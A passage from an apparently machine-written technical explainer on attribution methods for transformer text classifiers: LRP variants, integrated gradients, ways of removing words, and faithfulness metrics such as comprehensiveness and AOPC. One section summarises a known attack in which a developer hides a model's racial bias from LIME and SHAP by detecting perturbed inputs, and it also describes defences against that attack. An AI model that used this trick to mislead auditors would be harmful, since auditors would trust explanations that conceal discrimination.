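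Leave-one-out gives the same scores. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 9 to 1, a drop of 8, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 8, a drop of 1. The scores match because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear formula, here y = 4x₁ + x₂. The value of each hidden neuron appears once as a factor in its relevance and once in the denominator of the epsilon rule, so it cancels. This leaves each input multiplied by its overall coefficient, which is also how much the output drops when that input is set to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to justify treating LRP as a substitute for leave-one-out that needs less computation, then tests how far the resemblance holds in BERT.

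A bias also receives a share of the relevance. If h₁ has a bias of 1, the output becomes 11. The inputs keep their scores of 8 and 1, and the remaining 2 goes to the bias, which belongs to no word. Token scores from LRP therefore rarely add up to the logit exactly. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the software by setting all biases to zero, since the token scores should then add up to the logit exactly.

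LRP scores stop matching leave-one-out scores once the network contains anything nonlinear. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. LRP passes relevance through such a function unchanged. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 2 and LRP gives scores of 3 and −1. But removing x₁ leaves −1, which ReLU replaces with 0, so the output falls by only 2, and that is the leave-one-out score of x₁.

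In a text classifier, each token enters as a vector. LRP assigns a relevance to every number in that vector, and the token's score is the sum of these relevances.

### What attention adds

Self-attention, the step in which BERT's tokens exchange information, contains products, and the epsilon rule has no obvious way to divide those. For every token, the layer computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies the query of token j with the key of every token i to measure how well they match, turns the matches into weights that add up to one using softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

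Zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d
Aⱼ = softmax(Zⱼ)
Oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The formula contains two products, queries times keys and attention weights times values, with a softmax between them.

In 2 × 3 = 6, it isn't clear how much of the 6 is due to the 2. Gradient × input, a simple older method, multiplies each input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. It gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12 although the product is only 6. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that gradient × input generally breaks conservation, the rule that scores must add up to the output, in attention. They found a worse failure in LayerNorm, a step that divides the network's values by their standard deviation. Since doubling all the values leaves the result practically unchanged, gradient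 × input gives them a total relevance close to zero.

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This makes both steps linear, so the ordinary rule applies. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. All relevance reaching an attention step goes to the values, so the queries and keys that determined the weights receive none.

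Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation. Their method gives half the relevance of each product to each factor. The half that goes to the attention weights then passes back through the softmax by a rule based on its slope at the observed point,

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ × [ R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σₖ R(Aₖ) ]

and another equal split divides the result between query and key.

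To compare the two, suppose that "frowning" draws on only two words of the premise, "smiling" and "camera", and that each word's value is a single number. The query of "frowning" has a match of 1.10 with "smiling" and 0 with "camera", which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The value of "smiling" is 8 and that of "camera" is 0, so the output is 0.75 × 8 = 6. The two methods divide the 6 like this:

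| | Value of "smiling" | Key of "smiling" | Query of "frowning" | Absorbed by softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.18 |

Deleting "smiling" would move all the weight to "camera" and lower the output by 6. CP-LRP gives "smiling" a score of exactly 6, while AttnLRP gives it only 3.41. The output also depends on "frowning". If its query were zero, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would fall by 2, to 4. CP-LRP gives the query a score of 0, and AttnLRP gives it 0.41. CP-LRP therefore correctly scores the word that supplies the content but gives no credit to the word that selected it, while AttnLRP underestimates the effect of both.

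In AttnLRP, the softmax absorbs relevance because Achtibat and colleagues treat it as having a hidden bias. Even when every match score is zero, the softmax gives each of N words a weight of 1/N, which no word is responsible for. When they instead enforced strict conservation in one example by spreading the bias over the inputs, the scores grew to around 10¹⁵ and the highlights looked like random noise.

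There is good evidence for CP-LRP over plain gradient × input. Ali and colleagues started from texts made up of placeholders and restored the original tokens, highest scores first, while recording the probability of the correct class. On film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, this probability averaged 0.908 over the whole process with CP-LRP's order, 0.847 with gradient × input and 0.664 with a random order. Fixing LayerNorm alone gave 0.907, so also holding the attention weights constant added almost nothing in this test. It helped more in another test, which removed the lowest-scored tokens first and measured how much the output changed.

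Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify film reviews. They applied it to the difference between the model's positive and negative outputs and collected the scores of people's names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the classifier most strongly towards a positive verdict, and "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" towards a negative one.

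### Positions and general software

BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector. Without it, BERT would treat "a man bit a dog" and "a dog bit a man" as the same collection of words. LRP assigns relevance to the sum of the two vectors, so counting only the word's share breaks conservation. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, therefore divide the relevance between the word and its position in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. Newer models such as Llama rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, instead of adding position vectors at the input. Relevance must pass through the queries and keys to reach these rotations, so for Llama the method builds on AttnLRP.

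For a version of Llama 2 that classifies film reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.779 on a test much like Ali and colleagues'. Adding the positions' relevance to each token's score raised the result to 0.796, and the positions' relevance alone reached 0.771, surprisingly close to AttnLRP's result. However, each token's final score adds up only the positive parts of its relevance, so it cannot show that a word counted against the prediction, and the scores no longer add up to the output. Each token also still gets a single number, which cannot show which word the model took to come first.

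Each of these methods needs a rule for every operation in the network, which has made LRP harder to use than SHAP. As a shortcut, Ali and colleagues mark the attention weights and standard deviations as constants in the code and then run ordinary gradient × input. Arras and colleagues extended this shortcut to AttnLRP. On BERT, their version ran nearly twice as fast as the software Achtibat and colleagues had released.

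In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) go further and write rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Those rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for text, images and sound, with no code specific to any of them. To divide relevance across an addition, LRP needs the two numbers that were added, but software for training networks doesn't store them because their gradients are always 1. Their program postpones the division until it has recovered the numbers from further down the network. *HiLRP* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention in image networks. It sorts the operations into four kinds, three with their own rule and one that needs none, so a new design built from those four needs no new derivation.

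### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. The earlier example, in which either "superb" or "magnificent" is enough, can be written as f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each x is 1 if its word is present. When both words are present, both gradients are zero, so gradient × input fails as leave-one-out does, giving both words a score of zero.

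Integrated gradients gets around this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the actual text, and in between every number in every token's vector is partway between its baseline and actual values. In the example, the output rises over the first half of the line and is flat over the second. Each word's gradient is 1 for half the distance, so its score is 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. The scores satisfy completeness because the small changes in output along the line add up to the total change from one end to the other.

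Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They support the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. The Shapley value averages over many paths, so this result does not rule it out.

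In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check this and add steps if necessary. They applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The method sensibly gave high scores to "how many" in questions with numerical answers, but it also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

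Two variants of SHAP also use backward passes. Grad-SHAP averages gradients along lines from many baselines, and Deep-SHAP passes differences from a baseline down through the layers with rules similar to LRP's.

### When the same function gets different scores

Integrated gradients uses only the gradients of the function from inputs to output, so its scores don't depend on how the network computes that function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, which requires that two networks get the same attribution scores if they give the same output for every input. They used a pair of small ReLU networks to show that LRP lacks this property.

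You et al. found a simpler case that applies to AttnLRP's rule for products. In it, a network multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the backward pass splits the 24 equally between that product and the 4, then splits the product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. The 4 gets 12, and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

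| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| LRP, all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The third row uses Achtibat and colleagues' general rule, which gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance as long as the network doesn't group them. They derive the rule from Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

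A word's score can change with the order of multiplication, and how serious this is depends on what the scores are for. Such scores are useless to someone who wants to know how the output depends on the words. If the aim is to explain how a particular network arrived at its output, different explanations might be acceptable for networks that work differently inside, but even then the placing of brackets in a product is a poor reason to double a word's score.

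To see the effect in a working network, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without softmax for recognising handwritten digits. The networks shared all their weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for the two networks. BERT has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, and the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects BERT's scores.

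Invariance also doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. In the same experiment, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP's correlation was close to zero for both networks.

### How well the scores agree with leave-one-out

In their main experiment, You and colleagues used versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews, either single sentences (SST) or full reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time from the attention layers and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They then correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also deleted tokens in order of score, once starting with the lowest and once with the highest, and measured the difference between the two output curves. A larger difference means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

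| Method | SST, correlation | SST, curve difference | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, curve difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP does slightly better on the deletion curves. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both measures, though only slightly on the correlation. You et al. blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope of the softmax at one point. That slope can poorly predict the effect of removing a word entirely. In the example with "frowning", the rule assigned the query a relevance of 0.41, although removing it would have lowered the output by 2.

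They also tried holding the attention weights constant in only some of BERT's twelve layers. The correlation on SST rose mainly when they did this in the middle and later layers. With constant weights in layers 3 to 12 and AttnLRP's rules in the first two, the correlation was 0.53 and the curve difference 0.95, which beat both original methods on both measures. On IMDB it made little difference.

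The table also gives a reason to doubt leave-one-out as the reference. Its curve difference is slightly below that of both LRP methods on SST and less than half of theirs on IMDB. If its scores were the true importance of each token, ranking tokens by them should work at least as well as ranking by an approximation. Leave-one-out probably does worse because it misses words that duplicate each other, and a long review usually makes its verdict clear several times.

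A high correlation with leave-one-out therefore means that a method predicts the effect of single deletions well. CP-LRP is the better choice for that purpose on SST, but this doesn't make its scores more faithful in general. You et al. call leave-one-out a conceptual benchmark and acknowledge that hiding tokens may produce inputs unlike those the model learned from. The deletion curves have the same weakness, since they hide even more tokens.

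### Tests that favour AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method mostly on larger models. With Llama 2 on IMDB reviews, the curve difference was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and 1.23 for integrated gradients. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the figures were 10.93, 7.85 and 4.05. They ran integrated gradients with only 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so more steps might have improved its results.

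Achtibat and colleagues also used questions about a passage in which people had marked the answer, and counted how often the highest-scored token was inside the marked answer. For Mixtral, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, this happened 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5, which uses only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%. They attribute the large gap for Mixtral to its additional softmax and multiplication steps, which CP-LRP handles less well. They count the test as a measure of plausibility because it compares scores with human markings.

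Arras and colleagues tested the methods on subject-verb agreement, where a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and the subject should decide the choice. Over about 29,000 sentences, they checked whether part of the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. With BERT-base, it was in 78% of cases for AttnLRP and 69% for LRP with constant attention weights. With a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 88% and 69%. With GPT-2 small, constant weights did better, with 74% against 71% for AttnLRP. The test counts only sentences in which the model chose the right form, but a model can choose correctly because of some other word nearby, and a faithful method would then fail the test.

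Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family, since the models have mostly similar components. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared the two methods on 60 errors made by large language models and found them about equally good, with AttnLRP's highlights slightly more concentrated. Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a newer method for image networks that again holds the attention weights fixed. An analyst can't choose the better rule for a particular classifier from published results on a different model, but running both takes only two backward passes.

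## What it means to remove a word

LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out and integrated gradients all compare a text with versions that lack some or all of its words. But a classifier such as BERT has no input that means "no word here", so an analyst who removes a word always gives the model some other text, and the score depends on which text they choose.

### Four ways to remove "smiling"

Suppose an analyst wants to remove "smiling" from the premise of the running example and leave the hypothesis, "The kids are frowning", as it is. The usual options are:

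| Method | Premise the model gets | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Children and waving at a camera" | the effect of a shorter, ungrammatical caption |
| Placeholder | the caption with a mask, padding or unknown-word token instead of "smiling" | the effect of a gap where a word should be |
| Blocked attention | the full caption, but no other token can draw on "smiling" | the effect of cutting the word off from the rest |
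| Substitution | "Children laughing and waving at a camera", "Children standing and waving at a camera" and so on | the effect of "smiling" compared with other words that fit |

Deletion, which LIME uses by default, also moves every later word to an earlier position. The other methods leave the positions alone.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed substitution because they wanted to know how a model would react if another word were there, and not how it would react if the word were absent. They ask BERT which words could fill the position and average the classifier's outputs, weighted by each word's likelihood:

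p(c | x without i) = Σ_w P(w | other words) × p(c | x with w in position i)

For example, suppose BERT gives "smiling" a likelihood of 0.4 and "laughing" and "standing" 0.3 each. The classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 with "smiling" or "laughing" and 0.15 with "standing". The weighted average is 0.71, so "smiling" gets a score of 0.95 − 0.71 = 0.24. (Kim and colleagues compare log-odds, but this example uses probabilities for simplicity.) If deleting the word left a probability of 0.15, its leave-one-out score would be 0.80. Both scores are correct. The leave-one-out score is high because the contradiction depends on having a word like "smiling" there, while the first score is lower because another word could easily have produced the same contradiction.

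Substitution can also give a word a higher score than deletion does. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) give the example of a review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Of the methods they compared, only substitution gave "forced" a high score. The review is still negative without the word, but the classifier switched to positive when "warm" or "beautiful" replaced it. On MNLI, their substitution scores had an average correlation of only 0.60 with deletion scores and 0.58 with scores from replacing words with the unknown-word token.

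### Fragments the model never trained on

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to give the right outputs for whole sentences. It puts no direct constraint on the output for "Children and at", yet the classifier still gives every label a probability. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats all broken grammar as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then lower the positive score, whether or not the word expresses an opinion.

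Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a more extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The score compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for a lone mask, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. The output for the mask therefore depends largely on chance factors such as the random initial weights.

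An older objection to tests that remove words is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the altered text was strange. Hase and colleagues reject this objection for a trained model, because the analyst knows that replacing the words changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs it may reflect chance.

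Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a classifier can be confident about a fragment of a sentence. They kept the premise of each SNLI pair intact and deleted unimportant words from the hypothesis, one at a time, for as long as the predicted label stayed the same. On average, 1.5 words remained. One pair had the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street". The network labelled this pair a contradiction with probability 0.977. It still predicted contradiction, with probability 0.706, when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", a word that also occurs in the premise.

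People couldn't do the same. When crowd workers saw the fragments instead of the full hypotheses, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on entailment pairs and from 76% to 61% on contradictions. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since the network was never trained to give uncertain predictions. Hypothesis-only shortcuts may also contribute, because a different network gave the same label to 81.3% of a sample of the fragments.

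Such outputs feed directly into the scores, especially in KernelSHAP, where texts with one word left have a high weight.

### Repairing the model or its outputs

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their network to be as uncertain as possible about the fragments. Its accuracy on full SNLI pairs stayed at 85.7%, and the average length of the fragments that kept their label grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words. The fragment "dancing" became "two man dancing", which at least contains a reason for the contradiction.

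Hase and colleagues first measured which replacement affects a model least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, ten times each on SNLI and on film reviews, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy stayed highest with mask tokens and blocked attention. On SNLI, the next-best method was up to 1.6 points worse for BERT and 5.5 points worse for RoBERTa. Substitution was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. A caption with most of its words replaced may deserve a different label, so this gap doesn't prove that the substituted texts were less familiar to the models.

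Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the replacement methods. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Feng and colleagues train a model to be unsure about fragments, whereas Hase and colleagues train it to label them like the full text. The second approach seems risky for sentence pairs. A copy of the running example that keeps only "frowning" still has the label "contradiction", so training rewards the classifier for ignoring the premise. Both remedies also change the model, so neither can be used to explain a classifier that is already in use.

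Another repair takes less computation because it leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan. They multiply the logits by a small matrix and add a constant to each, choosing these numbers so that the labels for altered inputs match those for the originals as closely as possible. With three NLI labels, this takes only 12 numbers. On brain scans, the correction made LIME and SHAP scores more accurate, measured by whether the top-scored parts alone preserve the prediction. Because the correction uses only the logits, it can undo a general bias towards one label but not an unusual response to one fragment.

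Researchers still disagree about mask tokens. Kim and colleagues rejected BERT's mask token because it never appears when the classifier is trained for its task. Yet it was one of the two best choices in Hase and colleagues' test, perhaps because BERT learned to handle masks in its earlier, general training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a language model that learns by filling in masks, so the mask does come to mean "no information". Most large language models learn by predicting the next token and have no such token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless defends mask tokens for large language models as a way to avoid unfamiliar inputs, which is hard to accept for a model that never trained on them.

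*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It blocks attention instead, on the grounds that this excludes a token without adding a new signal. Large language models can also react to strange text in ways a small classifier can't. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that they may refuse to answer.

### Testing substitution

Substitution produces more natural text, but it has a built-in blind spot. The original word is one of BERT's candidates. If its likelihood is p, the score, as a difference of probabilities, is

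score = (1 − p) × [f(x) − average output for the other candidates]

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the premise "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and the hypothesis "A group of people prepare cars for racing". When "hot" is removed, BERT predicts it with a likelihood of 0.9997, so the word's score can't exceed 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on it. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights. Such words are common, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 60% of the time on e-SNLI.

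Kim and colleagues had reported that substitution beat placeholders. In their test, they replaced the highest-scored words with words from BERT and measured how fast the predicted class lost probability. Pham and colleagues repeated the test on e-SNLI and added a version that deletes the words. Lower numbers mean a faster fall, which is better:

| How the test removes words | Substitution scores | Deletion scores |
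|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scored best on the test that removes words the same way the method does, so these results can't show which is more faithful. Pham and colleagues point out that the same bias can affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

They also deleted or replaced the top-scored words in a set of film reviews and trained new classifiers on the altered text. If the scores are good, the new classifiers should do badly. Substitution had no clear advantage over deletion, and the only statistically significant difference favoured deletion. One missing word may not make a text strange enough for natural substitutes to help. On e-SNLI, deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and so did replacing it.

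The copies LIME makes of a text lack half their words on average, and the classifier's accuracy on them fell by 25.7 points. Natural text did help here, as LIME did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests on film reviews when Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's best guesses. The new word scores agreed slightly less with human highlights, but this agreement measures only plausibility.

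By contrast, *LIME-LLM* reports scores that matched human highlights much better than ordinary LIME's on all three datasets tested. The method has a language model write only 20 texts per explanation, half meant to keep the predicted label and half to change it. In the second half, it preferentially replaces words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The agreement with human highlights establishes plausibility, but some of it may come from how the language model itself selects important words.

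### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a classifier can discriminate by race on real cases while both methods produce explanations that make it look harmless. The developer can train software to detect altered inputs, then give those unbiased predictions and keep the biased ones for real cases. LIME and SHAP then give a reasonable account of the predictions on altered inputs, which affect nobody, but not of the predictions on real cases.

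Slack and colleagues used tables of data about defendants, communities and loan applicants, and found LIME easier to fool than SHAP. They didn't test text, but a caption with half its words missing is probably at least as easy to recognise as an altered table row.

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) propose comparing the classifier's predictions on altered inputs with its predictions on similar real cases. A mismatch suggests deception, and correcting for it restored the hidden features to the explanations. Other defences make the altered inputs more realistic, though Carmichael and Scheirer note that one such version of LIME needs experts to write rules by hand. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence.

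### Removing words from one sentence or both

With a sentence pair, the analyst must also decide which sentence to remove words from. Feng and colleagues shortened only the hypothesis. For tasks with a question and a document, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question, because it determines how the model should process the document. According to their *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability”*, they treated an SNLI pair as a single document, so words could be removed from either sentence.

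If only the premise can lose words, the scores show which parts of the caption count for or against the claim that the kids are frowning. If only the hypothesis can lose words, they show which parts of the claim count for or against a conflict with the caption. If both can lose words, the scores also depend on how the model treats pairs with one sentence missing.

Such pairs are common. With LIME's usual way of choosing deletions, about 14% of the copies of the running example lack the whole premise and 22% lack the whole hypothesis. Each figure includes the 9% that lack both. Without the premise, only "The kids are frowning" remains. A person might call this neutral, since there is no caption for it to contradict, or say that no label applies. The classifier still has to choose a label, and it can use only what it learned about hypotheses.

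Kim and colleagues found that hypothesis tokens scored about twice as high as premise tokens in 500 SNLI predictions. They suggest that the network learned to rely more on the hypothesis because SNLI reuses premises with different hypotheses. The network was only 63% accurate, so better classifiers may behave differently.

Substitution avoids empty sentences, but a language model that reads both sentences can copy a missing word from one to the other. The two sentences about balloons and cars both begin with "A group of people prepare", so each of those words is easy to guess. The scores of these words will be close to zero even if the classifier relies on the match between the sentences.

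## Testing whether scores are faithful to the model

Deleting, masking and replacing "smiling" can give it three different scores, and no list of the classifier's real reasons exists to check them against. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Most remove the words a method scored highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Others plant a cue in the training data, so they know in advance which words a faithful method should find.

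### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people highlighted the evidence for each label. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted label for text x, and r is the set of top-scored tokens, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's prediction depended on the highest-scored tokens. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, because the classifier then gives nearly its original probability from those tokens alone.

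Both measures depend on how many tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues use the average number that people highlighted in the dataset. They also average over several cut-offs, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [ p(x) − p(x without rₖ) ], for k = 0, 1, …, B

Here r₀ is empty, and r₁ to r_B are increasingly large sets of top-scored tokens. ERASER uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Sufficiency uses p(rₖ alone) instead of p(x without rₖ).

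Suppose a method ranks "frowning" first in the running example, followed by "smiling", "kids" and "children", and the classifier gives contradiction these invented probabilities:

| Top-scored words | Probability without them | Drop | Probability with only them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "frowning" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| "frowning", "smiling" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
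| all four | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.10. Averaging the four drops gives an AOPC of 0.44 for comprehensiveness, and averaging the four gaps gives an AOPC of 0.24 for sufficiency.

These results depend only on how a method ranks the words. In the earlier two-word example, leave-one-out and SHAP gave different scores but both ranked "frowning" first, so both would get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These measures therefore can't be used to tell which method divides the credit correctly.

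They can, however, reveal a difference that the SHAP scores leave out. The two classifiers discussed earlier had identical SHAP scores, but one needed both words together while the other treated them as separate clues. With the other nine words in place, removing "frowning" lowers the first classifier's output by 1.0 and the second's by 0.6. Keeping "frowning" and removing "smiling" leaves a gap of 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. If a top word has both a large drop and a large gap, its effect probably depends on another word.

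DeYoung and colleagues used LIME, gradients and attention weights to rank words by importance for a BERT-based classifier on e-SNLI. LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention weights and 0.081 for a random order. LIME also had the best sufficiency, where lower is better, at 0.389, but a random order scored 0.487, which was better than attention weights at 0.583.

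A sufficiency of 0.389 is poor compared with the 0.014 that LIME reached on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with much longer texts. One reason may be that a contradiction needs words from both sentences. The cut-offs also suit long documents better, since 5% of a typical SNLI pair is only one or two tokens, too few for almost any classifier to recover the label. The average score does not separate these two effects.

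### When the test resembles the method

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects that a removal test is itself an attribution method. If the test deletes a single token, comprehensiveness is exactly that token's leave-one-out score. A good result may therefore mean only that the method being tested resembles leave-one-out.

Pham and colleagues' comparison of deletion and substitution already pointed this way. Ju and colleagues went further and chose tests that made each of three methods the winner in turn. They used BERT on film-review sentences and compared leave-one-out, Kim and colleagues' substitution method, and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by replacing everything else with padding tokens. Higher is better in every row:

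| Test | Leave-one-out | Substitution | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-scored words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace them with words from BERT | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pad the low-scored words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

HEDGE ranked last until the test removed words by replacing them with padding, as HEDGE itself does. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using removal tests to rank methods, because nobody can say which way of removing words is faithful.

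Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, start from the same circularity but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that no method can score higher than leave-one-out on two published measures. The first checks whether deleting the top word changes the label, and the second correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting it. Anyone who believes these measures capture faithfulness therefore has no reason to use another method. No ready-made method is optimal for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but a computer can search directly for the ranking of words that scores best.

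Their search begins by trying every word in first place and calculating the resulting drop and gap. It keeps the 100 most promising choices, tries every remaining word in second place after each of them, again keeps the best 100, and continues until all the words have a place. On film-review sentences classified by RoBERTa, the results were:

| Order of words from | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
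|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Gradient length is the length of the gradient vector at each token. It measures how sensitive the output is to a token, but not whether the token raises or lowers the output.

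The search might exploit quirks in how the classifier responds to broken text. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence of this. The orders found by the search also did well on average on other measures and were competitive on tests with a known answer. Zhou and Shah recommend the search as an explanation method in its own right, which seems reasonable for someone who wants to know which deletions would change a prediction most. But that doesn't make the resulting order a general account of how the classifier works, and all the measures in the table still rely on deletion.

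The design of a new method can also introduce this circularity. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains a text by comparing its activations with those of other texts, which gives many candidate explanations. For each candidate, it deletes the top-scored words one by one and measures the average fall in probability. It then averages only the candidates whose fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean. The result beats the best competing methods on AOPC by a factor of 1.30 on average, but AOPC also measures the fall in probability after deletions, and the competing methods have no such filter. Some of the advantage may therefore come from selecting explanations with almost the same test that is later used to evaluate them.

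Removal tests are still useful for ruling methods out. If a method cannot beat a random order under any kind of removal, there is little reason to consider it faithful. Small differences between the top-ranked methods are much weaker evidence that one is more faithful than another.

### Removing the same amount for every method

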